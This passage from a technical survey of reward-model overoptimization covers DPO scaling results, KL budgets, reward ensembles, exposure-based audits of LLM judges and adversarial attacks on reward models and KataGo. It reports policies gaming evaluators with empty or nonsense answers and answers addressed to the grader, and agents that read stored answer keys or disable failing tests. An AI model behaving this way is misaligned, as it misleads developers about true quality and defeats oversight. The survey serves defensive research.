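Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of KL constraint. Their gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. All three methods produced the same rise and then fall in gold score as KL divergence increased. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic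 in d fitted them about equally well, so the results don't show that the logarithm is needed. Runs with a loose constraint often scored highest after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter models overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest models were the least prone to it.

In these methods the policy is in effect its own evaluator, because the implied score of an output is how much more probable it has become since the start of training. The policy and evaluator are the same network and so equally capable, but the comparisons still leave the scores of almost all outputs undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible outputs and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first output to the second and the other the reverse. A policy does best on DPO's training objective when it gives those two outputs equal probability.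 It does equally well whether it gives each of them 50% or gives both almost nothing and writes the third output nearly every time, although nobody has judged the third output.

### Agents

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) takes its gold score from a text game instead of another model. The agents do household tasks in the game, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, and the game records whether they succeed. Because a single success or failure at the end gives little guidance, a *process reward model* scores every step by how likely it is to lead to success. The policy and the process reward model started from the same 3-billion-parameter language model.

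In one run, the reward model had learned from 10,000 of the policy's own attempts. After 400 steps of policy training, the policy's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its process reward kept rising. The experiment is small, but its gold score is the success rate, which is what the developer wanted to improve, so the decline cannot be an artifact of a faulty gold model. The success rate is difficult to measure at scale, and Choudhury calls it an open question how to detect overoptimization reliably without measuring it.

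### How the budget grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues left open how much optimization a developer can apply with a given amount of labeled data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives an answer from a simple model. The possible outputs have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, the evaluator learns from M comparisons, and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point. Under these assumptions, the gain in true quality has two upper limits.

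The first bound comes from the divergence. A policy that stays within K nats of its starting point cannot gain more than σ√(2K), however good its evaluator is. This matches the rise in gold score with d that Gao and colleagues measured.

The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs and, in this model, give no information about any others. The policy can do no better than the best output that appeared in a comparison. Only a fraction p of these outputs will be relevant to any given prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

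The lower of the two ceilings applies, so the gain is at most σ√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))). Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and an evaluator for which the gain comes within a constant factor of this bound. Divergence beyond about ln(pM) nats brings no further gain, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats. This rule does not give the budget itself, because p is a stylized quantity that developers cannot look up. The bound predicts only that quality stops improving. For quality to fall, the evaluator has to be wrong about outputs unlike those it has seen, as real evaluators are.

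To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They optimized by best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and by reweighting the same samples to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score from best-of-n followed the square root of ln M with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.990 for a plain logarithm and 0.571 for a straight line in M. The pattern held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels, though the fits were slightly looser.

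This is good evidence that the returns to labeling diminish very quickly. It is weaker evidence for the budget rule, because these fits describe how high the gold score gets, not the divergence at which it peaks. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

### Early stopping and KL penalties

A developer who has measured the divergence where the gold score peaks can end training there, or add a KL penalty strong enough that moving further no longer improves the training objective. Gao and colleagues compared several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle sooner on the same curve, so it affected quality in the same way as early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. They warn that this finding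 may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

A penalty can also be too strong. When Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty under a verdict-only judge, the weakest gave the highest gold rating, 1,122 against 357 for the strongest. The policies moved less than one nat in all of these runs, measured on smoothed coordinates, and the researchers draw no safe threshold from the results. The developer in the earlier example would be in the same position at one nat, past most of the curve's upward slope but not yet at its peak.

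A divergence budget measured with one optimization method does not carry over to another. With best-of-n, divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. With reinforcement learning and no penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and the policy has to diverge much further than under best-of-n both to improve and to overoptimize. A limit measured with best-of-n, which takes little compute, is therefore a poor guide to the limit for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods look more alike when one plots the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak gold score.

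They also name a deeper problem with KL divergence as a measure. A policy can drift far in ways unrelated to quality, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior greatly while adding little KL divergence. Such small changes matter most for agents. An agent that disables a failing test once in a thousand steps has barely changed its probabilities per step, but every later step happens in a code base without that test. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes limiting the change in the *occupancy measure* instead, which is how often the policy ends up in each situation and what it does there. In all the reward-hacking benchmarks tested, this led to higher true reward than the usual limit on changes in action probabilities. Using χ² divergence instead of KL often worked better and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. The method needs an extra network to estimate the divergence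 from samples.

As the proof by Kwa and colleagues implies, a KL budget also gives no dependable protection against heavy-tailed errors.

### Ensembles

Another approach is to make the evaluator harder to exploit, so that the peak comes later. If several reward models err in different places, the rest will usually not overrate an output that one of them overrates. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2022 experiment with open models and an ensemble of five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model 7 billion. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often human annotators disagree.

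They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest of the five (worst-case optimization), and the average minus a penalty for disagreement (uncertainty-weighted optimization). For best-of-n, the last two showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500. The plain average did overoptimize when the labels were noisy, because a single member that badly overrates an output can pull the average up. The ensembles produced final quality up to about 30% better than single reward models did, and up to about 75% better with noisy labels.

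With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) eliminated it with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and the policy then lost much of its improvement. The gains held when the reward model was about as large as the policy. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reports that a single reward model with three output heads, which takes less compute, also reduced the late decline.

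Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about ensembles. They used human preference data instead of labels from a gold model, and pretrained their own reward models to compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Ensembles from different pretraining runs did better. On summarization, the summaries chosen by best-of-n beat the untrained policy's 90% of the time with different pretraining runs, 87.3% with different fine-tuning runs and 85.3% with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, quality as measured by a larger model still fell as training pressure increased, often with single reward models and least often with ensembles from different pretraining runs.

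They then looked for habits that training had amplified, and found five that no ensemble prevented. The assistant gave about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Under one reward, summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the source. Under a reward for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a vague summary contains little that could be false. Every member of the ensemble rewarded each of these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models tend to score borderline cases differently, whereas optimization moves outputs far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

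Coste and colleagues used a gold model's preferences as ground truth, and their proxies erred largely because of their size, seeds and noisy labels. Much of that error differs between ensemble members, so averaging their scores or taking the minimum removes it. Neither method removes errors that all members share, such as those that come from the data itself or from what pretraining teaches every model about good writing. Choudhury's result fits this account. He trained several process reward models for the text game on different parts of the data, hoping that they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them, but all of their scores kept rising.

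Ensembles are therefore worth using to delay the point where further optimization lowers quality, and for best-of-n they may be enough. But a developer should not treat agreement among the members as a sign that quality is still improving, especially when the evaluator is a copy of the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run overrate the outputs that the others score highest, so a panel of copies is likely to be less diverse than its size suggests.

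### Errors in the gold score and stronger policies

In most of these experiments, the gold score comes from a model that makes its own errors. Gao and colleagues note that their setup measures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. In the study by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories from one highly rated policy began with the same line. A different judge compared the best outputs from the two kinds of training and preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 contests, which is too close to show which was better. A policy can therefore score well on gold by satisfying a preference that the gold model shares with the proxy.

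A gold model trained on the same data as the proxy can miss some of the reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, then with a general-purpose language model that had not seen them. The evaluation with the language model revealed more reward hacking. The gold score should therefore come from a source as unrelated to the evaluator as possible. This is difficult for a developer training the most capable policy available, who has no larger model to use as gold. One option is to measure a weaker policy and a proxy of equal capability, using the strong evaluator as gold, and to treat the resulting optimization budget as a rough guide. Another is to collect trusted labels for a small share of the real outputs during training.

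The 2022 curves also come from policies too weak to study their scorer as the agents in METR's investigation did. Gao and colleagues thought that deliberate exploitation might come with abrupt changes that break the trends. A curve measured while the policy finds the scorer's errors by accident is weak evidence of what happens once it looks for them, and so is a curve measured on easy tasks or short runs, where the policy has less to gain from looking. The measured peak can set the initial optimization budget, but the developer still has to collect gold scores throughout the run and stop when they fall, even if some of the budget remains.

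## Auditing an evaluator for blind spots before training

A curve of gold reward against KL divergence shows how far a policy can be optimized against an evaluator before gold reward declines, but the developer has to train a policy to draw it, and the curve doesn't identify the flaw behind the decline. An audit before training looks for specific blind spots and estimates which ones the policy is likely to find, so the developer can fix those first.

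### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

As the one-in-10,000 example showed, a test on ordinary outputs can miss a serious blind spot. Real LLM judges have the same problem.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on an unusually easy task. Given a question and a correct reference answer, the judge decides only whether the policy's answer matches the reference. The paper tested the judges with ten answers that had no content. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were phrases that announce a solution without giving one. It also measured how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

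| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty answers accepted, on average | Highest rate for one answer on one question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM (7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for judging) | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted empty answers more than four times as often. A test made up of ordinary attempts to solve a problem cannot detect this fault. Zhao and colleagues discovered it when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to opening phrases of fewer than 30 tokens, and Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in that run, kept rewarding them.

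Making a judge more accurate can make it easier to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to check answers to math problems. On a difficult test set, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the judge's verdicts. After about 450 iterations the reward shot up, and the gold score, which came from GPT-4o, later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. A policy trained with the same judge before fine-tuning did not collapse, and it reached a higher peak accuracy on math benchmarks (57.3% against 55.6%).

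An accuracy figure can also be too high because the developer tuned the evaluator on the labels used to measure it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an LLM judge that rated code quality on a five-point scale. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge matched the reference scores 80% of the time on those 15, but only 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because senior engineers scored only the original 15, and a model calibrated to their scores labeled the rest. The suite is also small, but the gap is large enough that a developer should measure accuracy on labels not used for tuning.

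Accuracy also doesn't measure whether an evaluator's errors consistently favor certain kinds of output. Wahi's judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. It described the error handling as defensive. A policy can exploit a consistent preference for tidy-looking code, but not random noise.

### The audit

The audit replaces the single accuracy figure with a separate figure for each kind of flawed output. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a version based on *exposure*, which is how often the starting policy produces a flawed pattern (the pattern's *propensity*) times how often the evaluator accepts it. A policy learns to exploit a pattern only if it produces the pattern and the evaluator rewards it, so exposure multiplies the two rates and is low when either is low.

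1. List the kinds of flawed output that the evaluator might accept, and write a detector that can count each kind in thousands of outputs.
2. Measure how often the evaluator accepts each pattern by submitting examples as answers to several hundred problems.
3. Measure how often the starting policy produces each pattern by sampling several thousand outputs on the training prompts.
4. Multiply the two rates, then multiply by the number of outputs per training step. The result is the expected number of rewards that the pattern earns per step at the start of training.
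5. Rank the patterns by this number.
6. Decide which patterns to fix, and repeat the measurements after each fix.

Lyu and colleagues listed 14 kinds of flawed answer, 13 taken from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. Some are meaningless, such as lone symbols and random characters. Others claim to be correct without showing work, disguise a verdict in odd formatting, or are written as instructions to the grader. Detectors for these answers must not flag honest work, and those of Lyu and colleagues flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions.

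In step 2, the evaluator needs the same prompt and settings that it will have in training. Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of 1.2% of the flawed answers from Huang and colleagues, but two-thirds of the empty answers from Zhao and colleagues. The two studies used different prompts as well as different answers. Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompt and told the judge to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, the model's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school math, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-domain questions. Asking the judge to reason and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the overall rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. A developer who changes the judge's prompt after the audit therefore has to repeat the audit.

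The examples also need to be the strings the policy tends to write. Lyu and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for a particular string differed from the average for its kind by as much as 67 percentage points.

Step 3 takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues drew 16 outputs for each of 250 problems, or 4,000 outputs, about 5% as many as one of their training runs generates. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 outputs, its true rate is below 0.075% with 95% confidence. At 256 outputs per step, outputs with that pattern would receive at most 0.19 rewards per step on average, even if the evaluator always accepted them.

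Suppose an audit finds two patterns in a policy that will write 256 outputs per step.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's outputs | Accepted by the evaluator | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim of correctness without any work | 4% | 60% | 6.1 |
| An opening phrase without a solution | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |

A developer who looked only at acceptance rates would fix the opening phrase first and leave in place the unsupported claim, which is the larger danger. If the developer instead reduces acceptance of the unsupported claim to 5%, it earns only 0.5 rewards per step, and the opening phrase becomes the top priority.

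### Testing the prediction

To test whether exposure predicts exploitation, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces each one according to how many standard deviations its score is above the group's average. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. The judge's verdict was the only reward.

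The study ran four judges on both hard and easy math problems, with three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 24 runs. Three of these judges had 1.5 billion parameters, the same as the policy, and one had 0.5 billion. Another nine runs, all on hard problems, used three held-out judges, the largest with 35 billion parameters, to test whether the results carried over. Three control runs brought the total to 36.

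The policy almost never produced any of the 14 patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues added them by fine-tuning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers and replaced about a quarter of them with flawed strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, rotated across three seeds so that every pattern had each share once. Within a seed, all judges trained the same starting policy. This varied how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the judge's acceptance rate, so the experiment could show whether propensity matters causally. Lyu and colleagues recorded every exposure score before training.

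A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test outputs that followed it, were wrong, and still passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of propensity and acceptance rate. It had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs it had the highest value on neither measure, and only their product identified it.

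Another measure of the prediction is how often a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one. In the runs with the four main judges, this happens 97.4% of the time when patterns are ranked by exposure, 93.7% by acceptance alone and 84.7% by propensity alone. Acceptance alone probably does well on this measure because it already rules out the patterns that a judge almost never accepts. Exposure is better for choosing among the rest, which is what a developer with limited time has to do.

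Replacing a quarter of the fine-tuning data is a large change, so Lyu and colleagues also did six runs with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had higher exposure while the other had either higher acceptance or higher propensity. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure.

The judges' accuracy on the policy's own answers did not predict which of them the policy would exploit.

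| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Hard-problem runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.985 | 0 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.979 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.967 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.933 | 1 of 3 |

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen into a judge called R1-Distill-Verifier. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, but it accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and an empty opening phrase on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. Across the 36 runs, the lowest exposure at which any pattern took hold was 1.92 rewards per step. The original judge's highest exposure passed that level in only one seed, the one in which the policy exploited it.

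Results for the three held-back judges were similar. The 1.92 level correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of their nine runs. The 35-billion-parameter judge rarely accepted 13 of the 14 strings but accepted the other on 84.7% of problems, so a judge can reject almost every pattern on a list and still have a serious blind spot.

Doubling a pattern's exposure also roughly halved the number of training steps before the policy began exploiting it, which could help a developer choose how often to refresh the evaluator.

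### Why exploitation came only on hard prompts

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues had sorted the problems by how often the original policy solved them, about 17% of the time for the hard set and 76% for the easy set. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold.

The judges accepted 14.7% of the flawed outputs on both hard and easy problems. The difference comes from the comparison within each group of eight answers. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), and training reinforces it in proportion to that advantage. On a hard prompt, a flawed answer may be the only one the judge accepts, which gives it an advantage of 2.5. If the judge also accepts five honest, correct answers, the flawed answer's advantage is only 0.54. Early in training, the advantage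 was on average about 2.6 times as large on hard prompts as on easy ones.

Training reinforces a pattern only if the evaluator accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average output, so a refined audit subtracts the average acceptance rate from the pattern's own. In the example with two patterns, suppose the evaluator accepts 20% of all outputs on hard prompts and 65% on easy ones. The unsupported claim, accepted 60% of the time, does much better than average on hard prompts but slightly worse on easy ones. Training on easy prompts would therefore make it rarer, even though it receives 6.1 rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues tested a score with this subtraction. It ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for plain exposure, mostly because it no longer ranks patterns on easy prompts too high. This was a secondary analysis, not planned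 as a main test.

The hard and easy problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. But the mechanism is simple arithmetic, and many of the tasks that developers need a model to evaluate will also be hard for the policy.

### Blocking one pattern

A developer who finds a dangerous pattern can write a rule that rejects it before it reaches the evaluator. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one pattern blocked this way. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before because that pattern did not depend on the blocked one. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

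Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four blocked runs, while acceptance alone predicted it in none. In the fourth run, the frequency of the pattern with the highest remaining exposure stayed flat. The judge accepted that pattern 30% of the time and the average output 26% of the time, so training gave the policy almost no incentive to use it.

Exposure also predicts only which pattern spreads first. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the second pattern later displaced the first, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. Once one exploit fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches that exploit's rate, and only a pattern that the evaluator accepts even more often can gain. The opening phrase in the worked example earns few rewards at first, but the evaluator accepts it 90% of the time, so it could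 overtake the unsupported claim if the policy kept producing it. A developer planning a long run should therefore fix the patterns at the top of the ranking first, then those with high acceptance rates, even if their exposure is low.

### Policies that never produce the patterns

The study's main weakness is that the policy did not exploit the evaluator without seeding. Lyu and colleagues checked 174,760 outputs of the original policy and found only 19 that matched any of the 14 patterns. Even an evaluator that accepted all 19 would have given less than 0.03 rewards per step, about one-seventieth of the level at which exploitation began. The three control runs, which used a policy fine-tuned only on clean answers, showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

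The experiments are therefore good evidence about which pattern a policy will exploit first if it already produces several at appreciable rates, but weaker evidence about whether an ordinary policy will exploit anything. One realistic source of such patterns is fine-tuning data that contains other models' reward hacking. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 1% of such examples was enough for the behavior to return during reinforcement learning.

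A near-zero exposure does not make a long run safe either. Nobody seeded the policies that Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues saw collapse into empty or meaningless answers. Huang and colleagues' policy took about 450 iterations to collapse, longer than any run in the exposure study. It was also larger and started from a base model that had not learned to follow instructions, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Intermediate outputs may have led these policies toward patterns that they rarely produced at first.

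All of these experiments used problems with short, checkable answers and flaws that a simple program can detect. When the output is an essay or a code base, the evaluator may instead overrate a feature that varies by degree, such as confident tone or tidy formatting. A developer could still estimate how much the evaluator overrates outputs with more of that feature, but this would require trusted labels, which nobody needs to see that a punctuation mark does not solve a math problem.

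### Searching for unlisted blind spots

An audit that works from a list of blind spots misses any that are not on the list. In one of Wahi's systems, an optimizer that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions found that the judge favored explanations containing certain standard terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying defects.

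A low-effort way to extend the list is to look for patterns similar to the known ones. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases close in meaning to those they had already found and discovered more, including one that GPT-4o accepted on 16.1% of grade-school math problems.

A more thorough audit trains a model to attack the evaluator. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with two reward models, the target and a check. The attacker writes an answer to a prompt, and both reward models score it. If the target's score is above its average for ordinary answers to that prompt, the attacker's reward is the target's score minus a multiple of the check's score. Otherwise the attacker gets a large penalty. Suppose the multiple is 10 and both models' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer that the target scores at +1 and the check at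 −2 gets a reward of 1 + 20 = 21, while an answer that both score at +1 gets 1 − 10 = −9. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the target scores high and the check scores low. A filter then keeps only answers on which the two models disagree far more than usual.

Disagreement between the models is informative only for unusual outputs. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the attacker's answers. The method therefore trains an attacker to produce extreme disagreement instead of searching through ordinary samples.

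Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models with an 8-billion-parameter attacker model. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer higher than an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, they also trained a policy on each reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and counted how often its outputs met the same criterion.

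| Reward model | Success of the trained attacker | Success of ordinary overtraining | Example of a flaw it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 100% | 20% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron (70 billion) | 83% | 24% | Nonsense inside a long answer |
| Nemotron-4 (340 billion) | 79% | 18% | Answers without punctuation |

The human judges rated only 50 answers per method, so the percentages are approximate. LLM judges sometimes gave much lower success rates. A 405-billion-parameter model counted 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron as successful, compared with 83% for the human judges. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have fooled the LLM judge too, which is a reason to confirm attack results with trusted labels.

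The method has two limits that matter when the evaluator is close in capability to the policy. It cannot find a flaw that both reward models share, because their scores would agree, so the second model should come from a different pretraining run, as with ensembles. The search also takes a lot of compute, because training one attacker took about as long as training a policy.

The table suggests that ordinary training, which optimizes for the evaluator's score alone, reaches such flaws much less often than a trained attacker does. Each kind of flaw the search finds should therefore go back to step 1 of the audit, where the developer can measure its propensity and exposure.

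Some exploits bypass the evaluator's judgment. Wahi's agents once scored 47 out of 47 on a contract-analysis suite because they had read stored answers. In a clean environment, the same agent scored 68.1%. The perfect score revealed the cheating because the suite happened to contain one faulty case that no honest agent could pass. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately. They detect access to the answer key even when the developer doesn't know how the agent got it, but they don't detect an evaluator that overrates bad work.

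### Deciding what to fix

The ranking needs a cutoff, and the only measured one applies to a particular setup. Of the 21 hard-problem runs with seeded patterns, 13 had a pattern with an exposure of at least 1.92 rewards per step. The policy exploited something in 12 of those 13 runs and nothing in the other eight. The cutoff would probably differ for a longer run or a different training method, but a developer can find it with short trial runs on a weaker policy.

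For patterns above the cutoff, a developer can reduce exposure by making the policy produce them less often or the evaluator accept them less often. Removing flawed examples from the fine-tuning data does the first. For the second, the developer can change the evaluator's prompt, retrain it on the flawed examples, or switch to a judge that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with such a judge, a larger version of xVerify, and the judge's reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold score throughout the run. They think written reasoning gives a flawed answer more opportunities to influence the verdict. However, their evidence comes from checking answers against a reference, and a judge of open-ended work may need to reason.

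Where exact rules can recognize correct answers, the developer can apply the rules first and use the model to judge only the answers that fail them. This recovers correct answers in unusual formats, which rules alone often miss. It doesn't remove the model's blind spots, because a meaningless answer always fails the rules and then goes to the model. Huang and colleagues used this arrangement in the run that collapsed.

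The developer can also leave out prompts that the policy almost never solves, or postpone them until it has improved, because a single accepted exploit has the most influence on those prompts. This means less training on the hardest tasks. Whichever fix the developer chooses, they should keep running the audit's detectors during training, because a rising number of detections gives early warning that the policy has begun to exploit a known pattern.

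## Whether a more capable evaluator is harder to exploit

An audit finds blind spots one kind at a time and never finds them all. A developer might prefer to wait for a better evaluator, expecting blind spots to disappear as models become more capable. This would work only if greater average skill also made the evaluator reliable on the inputs it judges worst, and if the evaluator stayed ahead of a policy that is also improving. The developer could instead keep the two equally capable by building the evaluator from the policy's own weights, but then both might make the same mistakes.

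### A superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a clean test of whether skill brings reliability, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. The researchers estimate that 4,096 visits are enough to make it much stronger than the best human players.

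The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and played stronger versions of KataGo as it improved. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. It first learned to lure KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented premature passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

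A new adversary, trained against the patched program, found a different exploit. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. With just under 14% of KataGo's training compute, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits. Its win rate fell slowly as KataGo searched more, to 82% of 50 games at 1 million visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it did not win by playing Go well.

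KataGo's network also predicts who will win. In these games it typically put KataGo's chance of winning above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before KataGo lost the ring. This error is the closest parallel to an evaluator used in training, because a network with superhuman average skill overrated a kind of position that amateurs can learn to handle.

The researchers expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that withstanding an opponent is the main design goal of a Go program but one of many goals for other systems.

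### Attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The existing adversary then won none of 50 games at 32 visits. After further training against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. One was a later version of the developers' fix, with more than twice as much practice on ring positions. Another alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the convolutional networks that earlier programs shared. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

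| Defense | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

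Each row shows a different adversary. The one that won 91% of its games used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The others used variations on the ring. These variations look only subtly different to people, who can defend against all of them about equally easily, but what KataGo learned about one did not carry over reliably to the next.

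The defenses made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat the adversaries it had practiced against in nearly every game when it searched enough. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits was trained with less than 5% of the defended program's training compute, but it won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The adversary that won 42% at 65,536 visits was a different one, trained with 26% of the defended program's training compute. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding it, and that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. In their alternating procedure, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defender, so collecting the attacks was the bottleneck.

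### How far Go resembles policy training

A policy that trains on a fixed evaluator is in much the same position as the Go adversary. The policy gets a score after each attempt, and trial and error is enough to find a flaw that nobody has described.

The adversary, however, was trained only to beat KataGo, and its training encouraged it to explore. Starting from random weights kept it from just becoming a better Go player. A language model policy starts from competent behavior, a KL penalty usually keeps it near that behavior, and good work often earns a high score. These differences matter, since a dedicated attacker fooled the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues tested several times as often as ordinary overtraining did. The adversary could also consult KataGo's network while choosing its moves, whereas a policy normally receives only the score of a finished output.

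Exploits are also harder to detect in the language-model case. The rules of Go determine who won, so KataGo's developers could see the flaw as soon as someone exploited it. When a reviewer approves a bad code base, there is no comparable signal that it made a mistake.

The Go results therefore show that a system with very high average skill can still have exploits that take only a small share of its own training compute to find. The results are weaker evidence that ordinary training will find such exploits. KataGo trained for over 15,000 GPU-days without correcting the ring flaw, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it in the years since KataGo's release.

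### Larger language models

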